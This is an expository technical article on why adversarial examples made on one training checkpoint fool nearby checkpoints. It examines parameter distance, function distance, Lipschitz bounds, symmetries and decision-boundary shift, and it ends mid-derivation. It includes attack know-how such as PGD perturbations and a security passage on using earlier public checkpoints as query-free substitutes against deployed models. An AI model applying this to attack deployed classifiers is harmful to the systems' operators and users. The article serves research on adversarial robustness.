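# Parameter similarity, decision boundaries and the transfer of adversarial examples between training checkpoints

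## The claim and the terms it uses

By deliberately making very small changes to an image's pixels, someone can make a neural network that classifies images give it the wrong label, even when a person can hardly tell the changed image from the original. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named such inputs adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) dates the first publications on attacks against classifiers to 2004, when researchers altered spam e-mails to get them past linear filters. Szegedy and colleagues also noticed that an example made to fool one network often fools another, an effect researchers now call transfer.

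Adversarial examples also transfer between versions of the same network from nearby points in training. Training goes through the full set of training images many times, and each pass is called an epoch. An adversarial example made on the network after one epoch tends to fool it after the next epoch too.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reported that adversarial examples transfer well between checkpoints of the same training run in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (CVPR 2020). They explain that the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, change very little from one epoch to the next. They write of the models at different epochs, "we think that they are likely to have similar behavior" and boundaries that lie close together, and they expect high transfer for that reason.

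Zheng and colleagues are right to write "We think", because the sentence is a conjecture that motivates an experiment. In that experiment, adversarial examples transferred better between neighbouring epochs than between separately trained models. This measured only the last step in the chain from similar parameters to similar decision boundaries to transfer. They give no figure with the argument for how far the parameters or the boundary moved. Two sections later, they drop most of the hedge and write that "similar parameters between models tends to cause a similar decision boundary". Right beside this, they acknowledge an exception early in training, when the parameters change drastically and adversarial perturbations tend to be useless for later epochs.

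An earlier version of the idea appears in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, where Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) guessed that neural networks all resemble the linear classifier one would get from the same data. That classifier learns nearly the same weights whichever part of the data it is trained on, so its adversarial examples also stay nearly the same. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, illustrated this with two logistic regressions that learned to tell handwritten 3s from 7s on different subsets of the images and arrived at similar weights. For a linear classifier, similar weights give similar boundaries almost by definition, because the boundary is the set of inputs where $w^\top x + b = 0$. In a deep network, the parameters determine the boundary only through many layers of computation, so inferring similar boundaries from similar parameters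 needs a separate argument.

Katzir and Elovici, in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021), credit the boundary half of the explanation to *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016). Zheng and colleagues themselves point to the intuition behind attacks like the one in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). In these attacks, the attacker trains a stand-in to copy the target's answers and then attacks the stand-in.

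### Networks, training and checkpoints

A network takes a list of numbers $x$ as input. For a greyscale image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the list holds 784 pixel brightnesses. For a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes of objects, it holds 3,072 numbers. The network outputs a score $z_c(x;\theta)$ for each class $c$ and predicts the class with the highest score. Here $\theta$ is the vector of all the network's parameters.

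Training starts from random parameters and lowers a loss $L(\theta,x,y)$, a number that is large when the network scores the correct label $y$ badly. The usual method is gradient descent. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the parameters change, and each step moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta_t,x,y)$$

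The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. In practice each step averages the gradient over a small batch of images, so an epoch contains many steps. With MNIST's 60,000 training images and batches of 128, it contains 469.

The phrase "very little" can mean different amounts of change between neighbouring epochs, because the change over an epoch is the sum of hundreds of steps, each scaled by the learning rate. In their main CIFAR-10 experiments, Zheng and colleagues trained for 40 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.1 for the first 30, 0.01 for the next five and 0.001 for the last five. If the gradients stayed the same size, a step in the last five epochs would be a hundredth as long as a step in the first 30.

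A checkpoint is a network's parameters saved at one moment during training. A training run is one training process from one random start, together with the sequence of checkpoints it produces. The parameter distance between two checkpoints is the Euclidean distance $\lVert\theta_S-\theta_T\rVert$, which makes sense only when both models have the same architecture (the same layout of layers).

### Margins, boundaries and the attack

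The margin of an input is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

$$m(x;\theta)=z_y(x;\theta)-\max_{c\neq y}z_c(x;\theta)$$

If a network gives a picture of a cat a score of 5.0 for "cat", 4.2 for "dog" and less for everything else, the margin is 5.0 − 4.2 = 0.8. A negative margin means the network misclassifies the picture. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the margin is zero and the predicted class changes.

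An attacker makes an adversarial example by finding a perturbation $\delta$ that moves a correctly classified input across the decision boundary without changing any pixel by more than a fixed amount $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. Zheng and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.031 on CIFAR-10, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. The CIFAR-10 budget is about 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

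Goodfellow and colleagues explained how small changes to individual pixels can add up to a large change in a model's output. If a score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixels, with weights of average magnitude $\bar w$, then changing every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\varepsilon\bar w n$. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the total effect therefore grows with the number of pixels.

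The standard way to find the perturbation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that it is about as strong as any attack that relies on gradients alone. One step looks like this:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x_t,y))\big)$$

The attacker computes the input gradient $\nabla_x L$ and uses only the sign of each entry, which shows whether brightening that pixel would raise or lower the loss. Every pixel then moves by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ keeps the result inside the allowed set $x+\mathcal S$, here the images within $\varepsilon$ of the original at every pixel. For example, if a pixel starts at 0.500, with a step size of 0.007 and a budget $\varepsilon$ of 0.031, four steps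 upward bring it to 0.528. A fifth would bring it to 0.535, so the projection sets it to 0.531.

PGD-*k* means *k* such steps. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues is the case of a single step that uses the whole budget. Like training, an attack uses gradients of the loss, but it changes the image with $\theta$ fixed instead of changing $\theta$ with the images fixed.

### Source, target and transfer rate

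The attacker uses the source model's gradients to make adversarial examples, then tries them on the target model. Many papers call these models the surrogate and the victim. The transfer rate is the share of these examples that the target also misclassifies, whatever wrong label it gives.

Published figures do not all follow this definition. Papernot and colleagues use essentially this one. Zheng and colleagues report ratios between the source model's errors and the target model's errors on the same examples, rather than a share. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, count every attempt, including those that failed on the source, so the success rate can be higher on the target than on the source. In their benchmark, one-step attacks made on ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-50 itself 49.2% of the time and a different network, VGG-16,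 54.6%.

One more term comes from the defence side. Adversarial training means training on adversarial examples made against the current model, to make the model robust. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

For each batch, PGD approximates the inner maximum by finding a perturbation that produces a high loss, and a gradient descent step on the perturbed images then updates $\theta$. Because this step changes the model slightly, the attack strictly speaking has to start again.

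### Three links, three conditions

The explanation that Zheng and colleagues gave in one sentence contains three separate inferences. Let $\theta_S$ be the source checkpoint and $\theta_T$ the target.

1. Close parameters give close outputs. This holds if the scores do not react violently to small changes in the parameters. Parameter distance has no natural unit: a move of a given length may do nothing in one direction and wreck the network in another. The outputs also have to stay close at the adversarial input itself. Function distance, the average difference between two models' outputs on the same inputs, is often an average over ordinary images, and an adversarial example is not an ordinary image.
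2. Close outputs give a close boundary. This holds if the margin changes steeply where it crosses zero. Suppose the two models' margins differ by at most 0.1 everywhere. If the source's margin falls by 1 for each unit of distance travelled across the boundary, the target's boundary lies within about 0.1 units of the source's. If the margin falls by only 0.01 per unit, the same difference in outputs could move the boundary by 10 units.
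3. A close boundary lets the attack through. This holds if the adversarial example lies further past the source's boundary than the boundary has shifted at that spot. An attack that stops as soon as the label flips has almost no room to spare.

Katzir and Elovici make the last inference precise. An adversarial example transfers if and only if the original input and the perturbed one lie on opposite sides of some boundary of the target. Only the boundary's position relative to those two points matters, and two models could agree almost everywhere else and still disagree there. The overall similarity of two models' boundaries therefore doesn't determine whether a particular example transfers.

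They also list objections to the boundary account. One that applies directly to parameter distance is that the transfer rate can change when source and target swap roles. Goodfellow and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of the adversarial examples made on an ordinary network, while the ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of those made on the adversarially trained one. Similarity and $\lVert\theta_S-\theta_T\rVert$ are both symmetric, so neither can explain the difference alone. The conditions in the list can, at least in principle, because how deep an attack goes depends on the source and how steep the margin is depends on the target.

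The converse, that transfer implies close parameters, is false. Szegedy and colleagues found transfer between networks with different initial weights, and even between networks with different numbers of layers, for which no parameter distance exists. In *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, BenShmuel (2022) started two networks from independent random weights, and the average angle between their attack directions dropped from nearly 90° to under 40° after a single training step. He counted opposite directions as aligned, so the angle is not a transfer rate. Transfer between separately trained models can still fail, as *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) showed.

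A high transfer rate between two checkpoints does not show that their closeness caused it, because some transfer would probably also occur between two unrelated networks trained on the same task. Only the transfer beyond that level needs explaining, and measuring it requires at least a comparison with separately trained models.

### Why it matters

Practical interest in this transfer began with the time adversarial training takes. Zheng and colleagues needed 55 minutes to train a CIFAR-10 network normally and 2,027 minutes to train it adversarially with PGD-10, of which 1,813 went into making the adversarial examples. Using PGD-1 instead cut the time to 435 minutes, but accuracy under a 20-step attack fell from 47.07% to 22.3%. If last epoch's perturbations still work on this epoch's model, training can start from them and need fewer new steps. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust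 Transfer Learning?* (2025) still attributes most of the time in adversarial fine-tuning, where training continues from an already trained model, to generating the examples.

Transfer between checkpoints also matters for security. Developers publish models and then keep training them, or build products on top of a public model, and an attacker can run PGD on the public model without accessing the deployed system. Papernot and colleagues had no related public model when they attacked image classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, so they trained a simple substitute from 800 queries to each service. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of the resulting adversarial examples, and Google's misclassified 88.94%. An attacker who has an earlier checkpoint can use it as the substitute without making any queries.

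Katzir and Elovici think people overrate the threat from transfer, because an attacker who must not fail cannot know whether a particular example will work. The best-informed attacker they tested, however, knew the target's architecture, training method and data but not its parameters. Someone with last month's checkpoint of the same model knows much more, provided that last month's parameters still help predict this month's decision boundary.

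## From similar parameters to similar outputs

For a small change in a network's parameters, calculus gives the change in its outputs. Let $f(x;\theta)$ be one of the network's scores on the input $x$. If training moves the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta+\Delta\theta$, then

$$f(x;\theta+\Delta\theta)\approx f(x;\theta)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)\cdot\Delta\theta$$

Each entry of the gradient $\nabla_\theta f$ is the rate at which the score changes as one parameter increases. Multiplying each entry by the change in its parameter and summing the results approximates the change in the score. This first-order expansion leaves out terms that multiply changes together, which are tiny when the changes are small.

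A simple example is the network $f(x)=a\,\mathrm{relu}(wx)$, which has one input, one hidden unit and two parameters. The relu function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. At $(a,w)=(1,1)$ and $x=1$, the output is 1 and its gradient with respect to the parameters is $(1,1)$. To first order, raising both parameters by 0.01 raises the output by 0.02, and the exact rise is 0.0201. Raising $a$ by 0.01 and lowering $w$ by 0.01 leaves the output unchanged to first order, and the exact change is −0.0001. Both moves cover a parameter distance of about 0.014, but the first changes the output about 200 times as much as the second.

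The direction of a move therefore matters as much as its length. *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel* (2026) describes the gradient as the direction in parameter space that most increases the output at one input. A move perpendicular to the gradient does not change that output, to first order. In a network with millions of parameters, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to any given gradient. Training steps are not in random directions, so a step can change the outputs far more than random noise of the same length.

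Function distance averages over many inputs. For short moves, Dhawan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance*, write it as

$$D(\theta,\theta+\Delta\theta)\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top G\,\Delta\theta$$

There is no first-order term because the distance is zero at $\Delta\theta=0$ and cannot be negative. If $D$ averages half the squared differences in the outputs, the matrix $G$ is an average of products of gradients. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) treats a matrix of this kind as a metric on parameter space, which measures a parameter change by how much it changes the activity in a layer. Ordinary parameter distance weights every direction equally. In the two-parameter network, $G$ gives the direction "raise $a$, lower $w$" a length of zero at $(1,1)$.

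### The Lipschitz bound

The expansion only holds near $\theta$. A guarantee over a longer move needs a limit on the gradient along the whole way. If the gradient is never longer than $K$ anywhere on the straight line between the source checkpoint and the target checkpoint, then

$$|f(x;\theta_T)-f(x;\theta_S)|\le K\,\lVert\theta_T-\theta_S\rVert$$

This is a Lipschitz bound, and $K$ is a Lipschitz constant. If the same $K$ works for every input, the function distance is also at most $K$ times the parameter distance. This is the rigorous form of "similar parameters give similar outputs", and it is a theorem for ordinary networks with bounded weights and inputs. How useful the bound is depends on the size of $K$.

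Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, quote an earlier bound for a plain network with $D$ layers and at most $W$ units in each. If no single parameter changes by more than $\Delta$, the changes in all the outputs together add up to at most

$$(W\lVert x\rVert_\infty+1)\,W D^2R^{D-1}\,\Delta$$

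Here $\lVert x\rVert_\infty$ is the largest absolute entry of the input, and $R$ limits the size of each layer's weights, measured for instance by the largest sum of absolute weights into one unit. The parameter distance is at least $\Delta$, the largest change in any single parameter, so the bound also holds with the parameter distance in place of $\Delta$.

For a network with five layers of 100 units, inputs no larger than 1, and weights that average 0.1 in size, $R$ is about 10 and the constant is about 2.5 billion. If no parameter moved by more than 0.001, the bound would still allow the scores to change by 2.5 million in total. The scores in a classifier usually differ by a few units, so the bound is too loose to rule out a change in the predicted class.

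The factor $R^{D-1}$ makes the bound grow exponentially with depth. In this example, each extra layer multiplies it by 10. By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to a weight in one layer includes the product of the weights in all the other layers. The bound describes the worst case in every layer at once, where every unit is on, all contributions have the same sign, and the parameters move in the direction that changes the output most. In a real network, many of these contributions cancel.

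Worst-case bounds on a network's error on new data can also be far from what happens in practice. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) evaluated one such bound, which adds up products of weights, for ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, on the large photo collection ImageNet. The bound was roughly 30 orders of magnitude too large to match the observed error. It doesn't concern changes in the parameters, but like the worst-case bounds that do, it assumes that nothing cancels.

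### What one training step does to the outputs

The claim that Zheng and colleagues made concerns the moves that training makes, and for a single gradient step the expansion gives a much more informative answer than the Lipschitz bound. Suppose the step uses a batch of $B$ training examples. To keep the formula short, suppose also that the network has a single score. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss on example $i$ is $\ell'_i\,\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta)$, where $\ell'_i$ is the rate at which the loss on that example rises with the score. Putting the step into the first-order expansion gives

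$$f(x;\theta_{t+1})-f(x;\theta_t)\approx-\frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}k(x,x_i)\,\ell'_i,\qquad k(x,x_i)=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_t)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta_t)$$

Researchers call $k$ the tangent kernel. It is large when the parameters that strongly affect the output on the training example $x_i$ also affect the output on $x$ in the same direction. Each example in the batch therefore changes the output on $x$ by an amount that depends on the learning rate, on how poorly the network fits that example, and on $k$. If the network already fits an example well, $\ell'_i$ is near zero and the example barely changes the output. This alone can make the outputs settle late in training, even at a constant learning rate.

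In the two-parameter network, the kernel for positive inputs is $k(x,x')=(a^2+w^2)\,xx'$. Suppose the parameters are $(1,1)$, the learning rate is 0.01, the loss is half the squared error, and the only training example is $x'=1$ with a target of 1.1. The network outputs 1 there, so $\ell'$ is −0.1. One step raises the output at $x=2$ from 2 to 2.004. A training example at $x'=-1$ would leave every output unchanged, because the relu outputs zero for that input and the kernel is zero.

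The change is proportional to $\eta$, so a tenth of the learning rate gives a tenth of the change. The terms the formula leaves out are of order $\eta^2$, so a smaller step also makes the formula more accurate. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) derives the same pattern for the training loss. Zheng and colleagues cut the learning rate a hundredfold during training, which, other things being equal, would cut the output change per step by about the same factor.

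The effect of an epoch is harder to predict than that of a single step. If the 469 steps of an MNIST epoch all had length $s$, they would move the parameters a distance of $469s$ if they pointed the same way, but only about $\sqrt{469}\,s$, or $22s$, if their directions were unrelated. The kernel also changes as the parameters move, so the kernel from the start of the epoch can't be used for all 469 steps. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) measures this change as the distance between the kernels computed on a set of inputs at two points in training.

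### Rescaling and permutation

The same function can have very different gradients depending on how the network's parameters encode it, so the gradient is not a property of the function itself, although it has been treated as one so far.

In $a\,\mathrm{relu}(wx)$, multiplying $w$ by 10 and dividing $a$ by 10 doesn't change the output for any $x$. The table compares this rescaling with adding 0.1 to $a$, first at the original parameters and then at the rescaled ones.

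| Start $(a,w)$ | End $(a,w)$ | Parameter distance | Output at $x=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0.1, 10) | 9.04 | 1 → 1 |
| (1, 1) | (1.1, 1) | 0.1 | 1 → 1.1 |
| (0.1, 10) | (0.2, 10) | 0.1 | 1 → 2 |

Moving the parameters by 9 leaves the output unchanged, while moving them by 0.1 raises it by 10% from one starting point and doubles it from the other. The effect of the training step in the last example also depends on the starting point, even though both points give the same function before the step. At $(0.1,10)$ the kernel is about $100\,xx'$ instead of $2\,xx'$, so the same example at the same learning rate raises the output at $x=2$ by 0.2 instead of 0.004.

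In any network with at least one relu layer, multiplying the weights going into that layer by $\alpha$ and dividing the weights coming out of it by $\alpha$ leaves the function unchanged, but can change the derivatives with respect to the parameters by any amount. Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*, credit this observation to a 2017 paper by Dinh and co-authors. Sharpness, the rate at which the loss rises when the parameters move, therefore also depends on how the parameters encode the function.

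The first row of the table shows that distant parameters can give the same outputs. This doesn't undermine the explanation of transfer, which needs close parameters to give close outputs. The third row does undermine it, because at $(0.01,100)$ adding 0.1 to $a$ multiplies the output by eleven, and more extreme encodings of the same function increase this factor without limit. No parameter distance is therefore small enough to guarantee similar outputs for every encoding of the same function.

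The first row also shows where the first-order expansion fails. From $(1,1)$, it predicts that moving to $(0.1,10)$ will raise the output at $x=1$ by $-0.9+9=8.1$, when the true change is zero. The expansion adds the separate effects of $a$ and $w$, but the network multiplies the two parameters. Dhawan and colleagues encountered this problem in networks that learn several tasks in sequence, where the aim is to keep the outputs on old tasks from changing. In several of their examples, even the exact second-order formula for function distance worked poorly. They replaced it with an approximation that keeps the products of weights across layers and only simplifies the relu units. This approximation correctly predicts zero change for the move to $(0.1,10)$.

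Gonon and colleagues repair the Lipschitz bound in a similar way, by replacing the parameters with products of weights along every path from an input to an output. The small network has one path, and its product is $aw$. This product equals 1 at both $(1,1)$ and $(0.1,10)$, so the distance between those two points becomes 0. Adding 0.1 to $a$ gives a distance of 0.1 at the first point and 1 at the second, which equal the changes in the output at $x=1$. Gonon and colleagues prove that the outputs of two networks differ by at most this path distance, times the largest input entry if that is above 1, provided no parameter changes sign between the two networks.

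The path distance is a much better measure, but it is awkward to use on training checkpoints because a deep network has too many paths to list. The quick exact method works when the path products in one network are all at least as large as in the other, as happens when someone deletes weights from a trained network. Between two checkpoints, some weights grow and others shrink, so the quick method gives only a lower bound on the path distance. Weights close to zero may also change sign over an epoch. The theory doesn't cover attention, the central mechanism in today's language models.

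Reordering hidden units can also change a network's parameters without changing its function. For example, the network $a_1\mathrm{relu}(w_1x)+a_2\mathrm{relu}(w_2x)$ has two hidden units. If its parameters $(a_1,w_1,a_2,w_2)$ are $(1,2,3,-1)$, swapping the units gives $(3,-1,1,2)$. The parameter distance is $\sqrt{26}$, about 5.1, but the function is the same because the order of addition doesn't matter. A layer of 100 units has about $10^{158}$ such orderings. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) treats permutation and rescaling together as symmetries, transformations of the weights that leave the function unchanged.

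Researchers who compare separately trained networks often try to match up the units first. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) follows copies of a network that start with slightly different parameters. It reports the distance between the copies' parameters and the loss barrier, which is how much the training loss rises along the straight line between them. It then reorders one copy's units to bring its weights as close as possible to the other's and measures the barrier again. If reordering removes most of the barrier, the copies differed mainly in the order of their units.

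Permutation probably matters very little between neighbouring checkpoints of one run. To swap two units, training would have to move each unit's weights to the other's values, and that movement would show up in the parameter distance. Extreme rescaling may also be rare. When Zhang and colleagues rescaled a network by hand and then continued training it, their flatness measures quickly returned to more typical values. The permutation and rescaling symmetries mean that parameter distance alone can't guarantee anything, but how misleading it is during ordinary training has to be measured.

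### Function distance along a training run

Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, measured how much a network's outputs change during training. They trained a network with four convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones on CIFAR-10, using a learning rate of 0.1, and recorded its outputs on held-out images at different points in training. They defined the function distance between two points as the square root of the average squared difference between these outputs. A few hundred images were generally enough to estimate this distance to within a few percent.

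They then plotted function distance against parameter distance at three scales: from one update to the next, from one epoch to the next, and from the random initialization to the current point in training. At all three scales, the function changed more per unit of parameter distance early in training than late. This ratio levelled off around epoch 60, about when the test error stopped improving. Parameters and outputs still changed noticeably from epoch to epoch after that, but in a nearly constant proportion.

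The two distances did not even rise and fall together consistently:

- Between single updates they went together late in training, and less so early on, when the network learned fastest.
- Between successive epochs the correlation was negative for most of training. Epochs in which the parameters moved further tended to be epochs in which the outputs changed less.
- Measured from the random start, the relation was clean and positive, but its slope changed along the way.

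The comparison between epochs matters most here because the argument for transfer is about neighbouring epochs. For most of training in that run, pairs of neighbouring epochs with closer parameters tended to have less similar outputs.

Zheng and colleagues say perturbations become less effective early in training because the parameters change drastically. The falling ratio suggests another reason, which is that a given parameter change affected the outputs more early in training than later in the run that Benjamin and colleagues measured. Perturbations could therefore become less effective early on even if the parameters moved no further than they do later. This evidence is only suggestive, because Benjamin and colleagues trained their network normally and Zheng and colleagues trained theirs adversarially.

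Parameter distance is still a reasonable stand-in for function distance within the same run once the ratio has settled, but it fails for comparisons across stages of training or between runs with different settings. When Benjamin and colleagues repeated the measurements without batch normalisation, a layer that rescales the signals inside the network, the parameters moved further for the same change in the outputs. When they trained without weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero, the change in the outputs per epoch grew as training went on, whereas with weight decay it had shrunk. In every version the ratio still changed considerably over the run. A network trained on MNIST showed a similar pattern, with most of the change in its outputs happening in the first epoch.

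Measuring outputs after the softmax may explain part of the falling ratio. The softmax is the last operation in a classifier, and it turns scores into probabilities between 0 and 1. Once a network is confident, changes in its scores barely change its probabilities. With two classes, widening the gap between the scores from 1 to 1.5 raises the probability of the leading class from 0.73 to 0.82, but widening it from 6 to 6.5 raises the probability by only 0.001. The margin depends on the scores, so a network's margins could still be changing when its probabilities were nearly constant.

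An average over ordinary images can also be small even if the output changes a lot on a few of them. If the output changed by 0.5 on one image in a hundred and not at all on the others, this function distance would be only 0.05. The output could easily change a lot on an adversarial example, since the attacker picked it for its effect on one particular set of parameters.

Benjamin and colleagues also trained the network from three random starts on a subset of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The parameters began far apart and moved further apart, but the outputs began nearly the same and changed in almost the same way during the first part of training before diverging. Training therefore produced large parameter distances alongside small function distances, without anyone rescaling or reordering the parameters by hand.

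### Newer measurements, including language models

In *Function-Space Learning Rates*, Milsom, Anson and Aitchison (2025) measured how much each part of a network contributes to the change in its outputs. For one block of parameters at a time, such as a layer's weight matrix, they used a first-order expansion to compute the typical size of the resulting change in the outputs. Doing this directly would need a separate gradient for every output on every example. Instead, they summed all the outputs using random weights drawn from a normal distribution. The variance of the change in this sum equals the squared size of the change in the outputs, so one extra gradient computation gives a usable estimate.

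The experiments used a small image network trained on CIFAR-10 and a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, with only two blocks. Both were trained at a constant learning rate with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step for each parameter separately. For most blocks of parameters, the effect of a step on the scores fell early in training. This agrees with Benjamin and colleagues, although they measured the change per unit of parameter distance rather than per training step. Since these are scores and not probabilities, the softmax can't be the whole reason for the fall.

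In the image network, the input and hidden layers later started to have more effect again. In the transformer, the effect of the embedding layer, which turns words into lists of numbers, rose throughout training. Milsom and colleagues suggest that the later layers start out as noise that scrambles the signal from the embeddings, and that this signal reaches the output more clearly as those layers learn. The size of the effect also differed greatly between blocks of parameters. Steps in the second weight matrix of the transformer's feedforward part had about ten times the effect of steps in the readout layer, although the readout layer produces the scores directly. A single parameter distance for the whole network hides these differences.

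Another experiment by Milsom and colleagues comes close to testing rescaling in practice. In one version of their transformer, a normalisation step follows almost every block of weights, so multiplying those weights by a constant does not change the output. But networks that started with larger or smaller weights trained very differently at the same learning rate. When the researchers adjusted each block's learning rate so that its steps changed the outputs equally, the results were almost identical at every starting scale.

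Fine-tuning two existing language models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, with small add-on matrices called LoRA adapters gave a similar result. For the Llama model, the best learning rate rose more than tenfold as the adapters' rank, which sets their size, went from 2 to 32. Matching the changes in the outputs removed most or all of that shift. In both experiments, the size of the step in outputs was a better predictor of how training would go than its size in parameters.

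In contrast to the falling ratio, a second set of measurements suggests that networks become more sensitive to parameter changes as training continues. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 15 to 90 million parameters on between 4 and 128 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They then added random noise of a fixed size to the finished parameters and measured perplexity, a score of how badly a model predicts text. The longer a model had trained, the more the same noise raised its perplexity.

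The two results can both be right. Perplexity measures how much worse the predictions get, and a model that has learned little already predicts poorly, so noise can change its outputs a lot without making its predictions much worse. The noise also points in random directions, while Benjamin and colleagues followed the directions that training took. A well-trained network's outputs could easily change little along those directions but a lot along random ones.

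Fine-tuning on a new task can leave that path. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on mathematics, code and question answering, and found that at a given learning rate, longer pre-training again led to more damage to the original predictions. They acknowledge that a fixed learning rate only roughly corresponds to a fixed parameter distance. They also found a related effect in OLMo-1B, a public model with about a billion parameters. After the same kind of instruction tuning, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on a test of following instructions than the one from 2.3 trillion, even though the untuned model had kept improving. Models with 7 billion parameters did not show this drop at up to 3 trillion tokens. If an attacker uses a public base model to fool a fine-tuned version of it, a small parameter distance is therefore weaker evidence that the two models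 behave alike when the base model was trained for a very long time.

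## From similar outputs to a nearby decision boundary

A change in a network's outputs moves its decision boundary by an amount that depends on how steeply the margin falls as the input changes. Take a point $\hat x$ on the source's boundary, where the source's margin is zero, and let $\Delta m$ be the target's margin at the same point. If $\Delta m$ is positive, the target still classifies $\hat x$ correctly and its boundary lies a little further out. Moving the input by a small vector $u$ brings the target's margin, to first order, to

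$$m(\hat x+u;\theta_T)\approx\Delta m+\nabla_x m\cdot u$$

The shortest $u$ that makes this zero points straight down the gradient. Its length is the distance between the two boundaries at that spot:

$$\text{shift}\approx\frac{|\Delta m|}{\lVert\nabla_x m\rVert}$$

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, proved a version of this for parameters that move continuously. They follow the boundary point $\hat x$ nearest to a given image. The margin at $\hat x$ has to stay zero, so the point must move just far enough to cancel whatever the parameters add to the margin. If $R$ is the distance from the image to $\hat x$ and $\theta'$ is the velocity of the parameters, then

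$$\frac{dR}{dt}=\frac{\nabla_\theta m(\hat x;\theta)\cdot\theta'}{\lVert\nabla_x m(\hat x;\theta)\rVert_q}$$

The numerator is the first-order change in the output from a parameter change, so the formula joins the first two links of the explanation. For Euclidean distance, $q$ is 2 and the denominator is the ordinary length of the gradient. For a per-pixel budget, $q$ is 1 and the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, since small changes to many pixels add up.

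### Three linear models

An example with two inputs shows all of this exactly. Each model has the margin $w^\top x-5$. Model A has weights (3, 4), model B, the next checkpoint, has (3.2, 3.9), and model C, trained separately, has (4, 3). At the input $x=(2,1)$, their margins are 5, 5.3 and 6.

A's input gradient is its weight vector, which has length 5, so an attacker lowers A's margin fastest by moving $x$ along $-(0.6, 0.8)$. Moving a distance $r$ in this direction gives margins of $5-5r$ for A, $5.3-5.04r$ for B and $6-4.8r$ for C. The attack therefore crosses the three boundaries at $r$ = 1.00, 1.05 and 1.25.

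| Step $r$ | Margin of A | Margin of B | Margin of C | Models fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | −0.10 | 0.16 | 1.10 | A |
| 1.10 | −0.50 | −0.24 | 0.72 | A and B |
| 1.30 | −1.50 | −1.25 | −0.24 | A, B and C |

The shift formula reproduces the gaps. At A's boundary point, (1.4, 0.2), B's margin is 0.26 and falls by 5.04 per unit along the attack's path, so B's boundary is 0.05 further along. C's margin there is 1.2 and falls by 4.8 per unit, so C's boundary is 0.25 further along. The relevant slope on a fixed path is the slope along that path, which for C is 4.8 instead of the full 5 because A's direction of attack isn't quite the direction in which C's margin falls fastest.

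The parameter distance from A to B is 0.22. Changing A's weights by (−0.1, 0.7) moves them about three times as far but keeps the margin at (1.4, 0.2) at exactly zero. The resulting model, with weights (2.9, 4.7), has its boundary at $r=1.00$, like A, so every attack along this path that fools A also fools this model.

The steepness of the margin matters just as much. Dividing A's weights and bias by 10 doesn't move its boundary, but the margin now falls by only 0.5 per unit. If the next checkpoint's margin were again 0.26 higher, the boundary would move by 0.52, and even the step of 1.30 would no longer fool that checkpoint. Multiplying A's weights and bias by 10 instead raises the margin at $x$ from 5 to 50 without moving the boundary. Function distance is therefore a poor guide to the boundary until one divides it by the slope. Xu and colleagues similarly point out that, for single models,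 a larger margin in the scores doesn't have to mean a larger distance to the boundary.

### How deep an attack has to go

Suppose an attack drives the source's margin to $-d$ at the attacked input $x'$. The target also misclassifies $x'$ whenever

$$|m(x';\theta_T)-m(x';\theta_S)|<d$$

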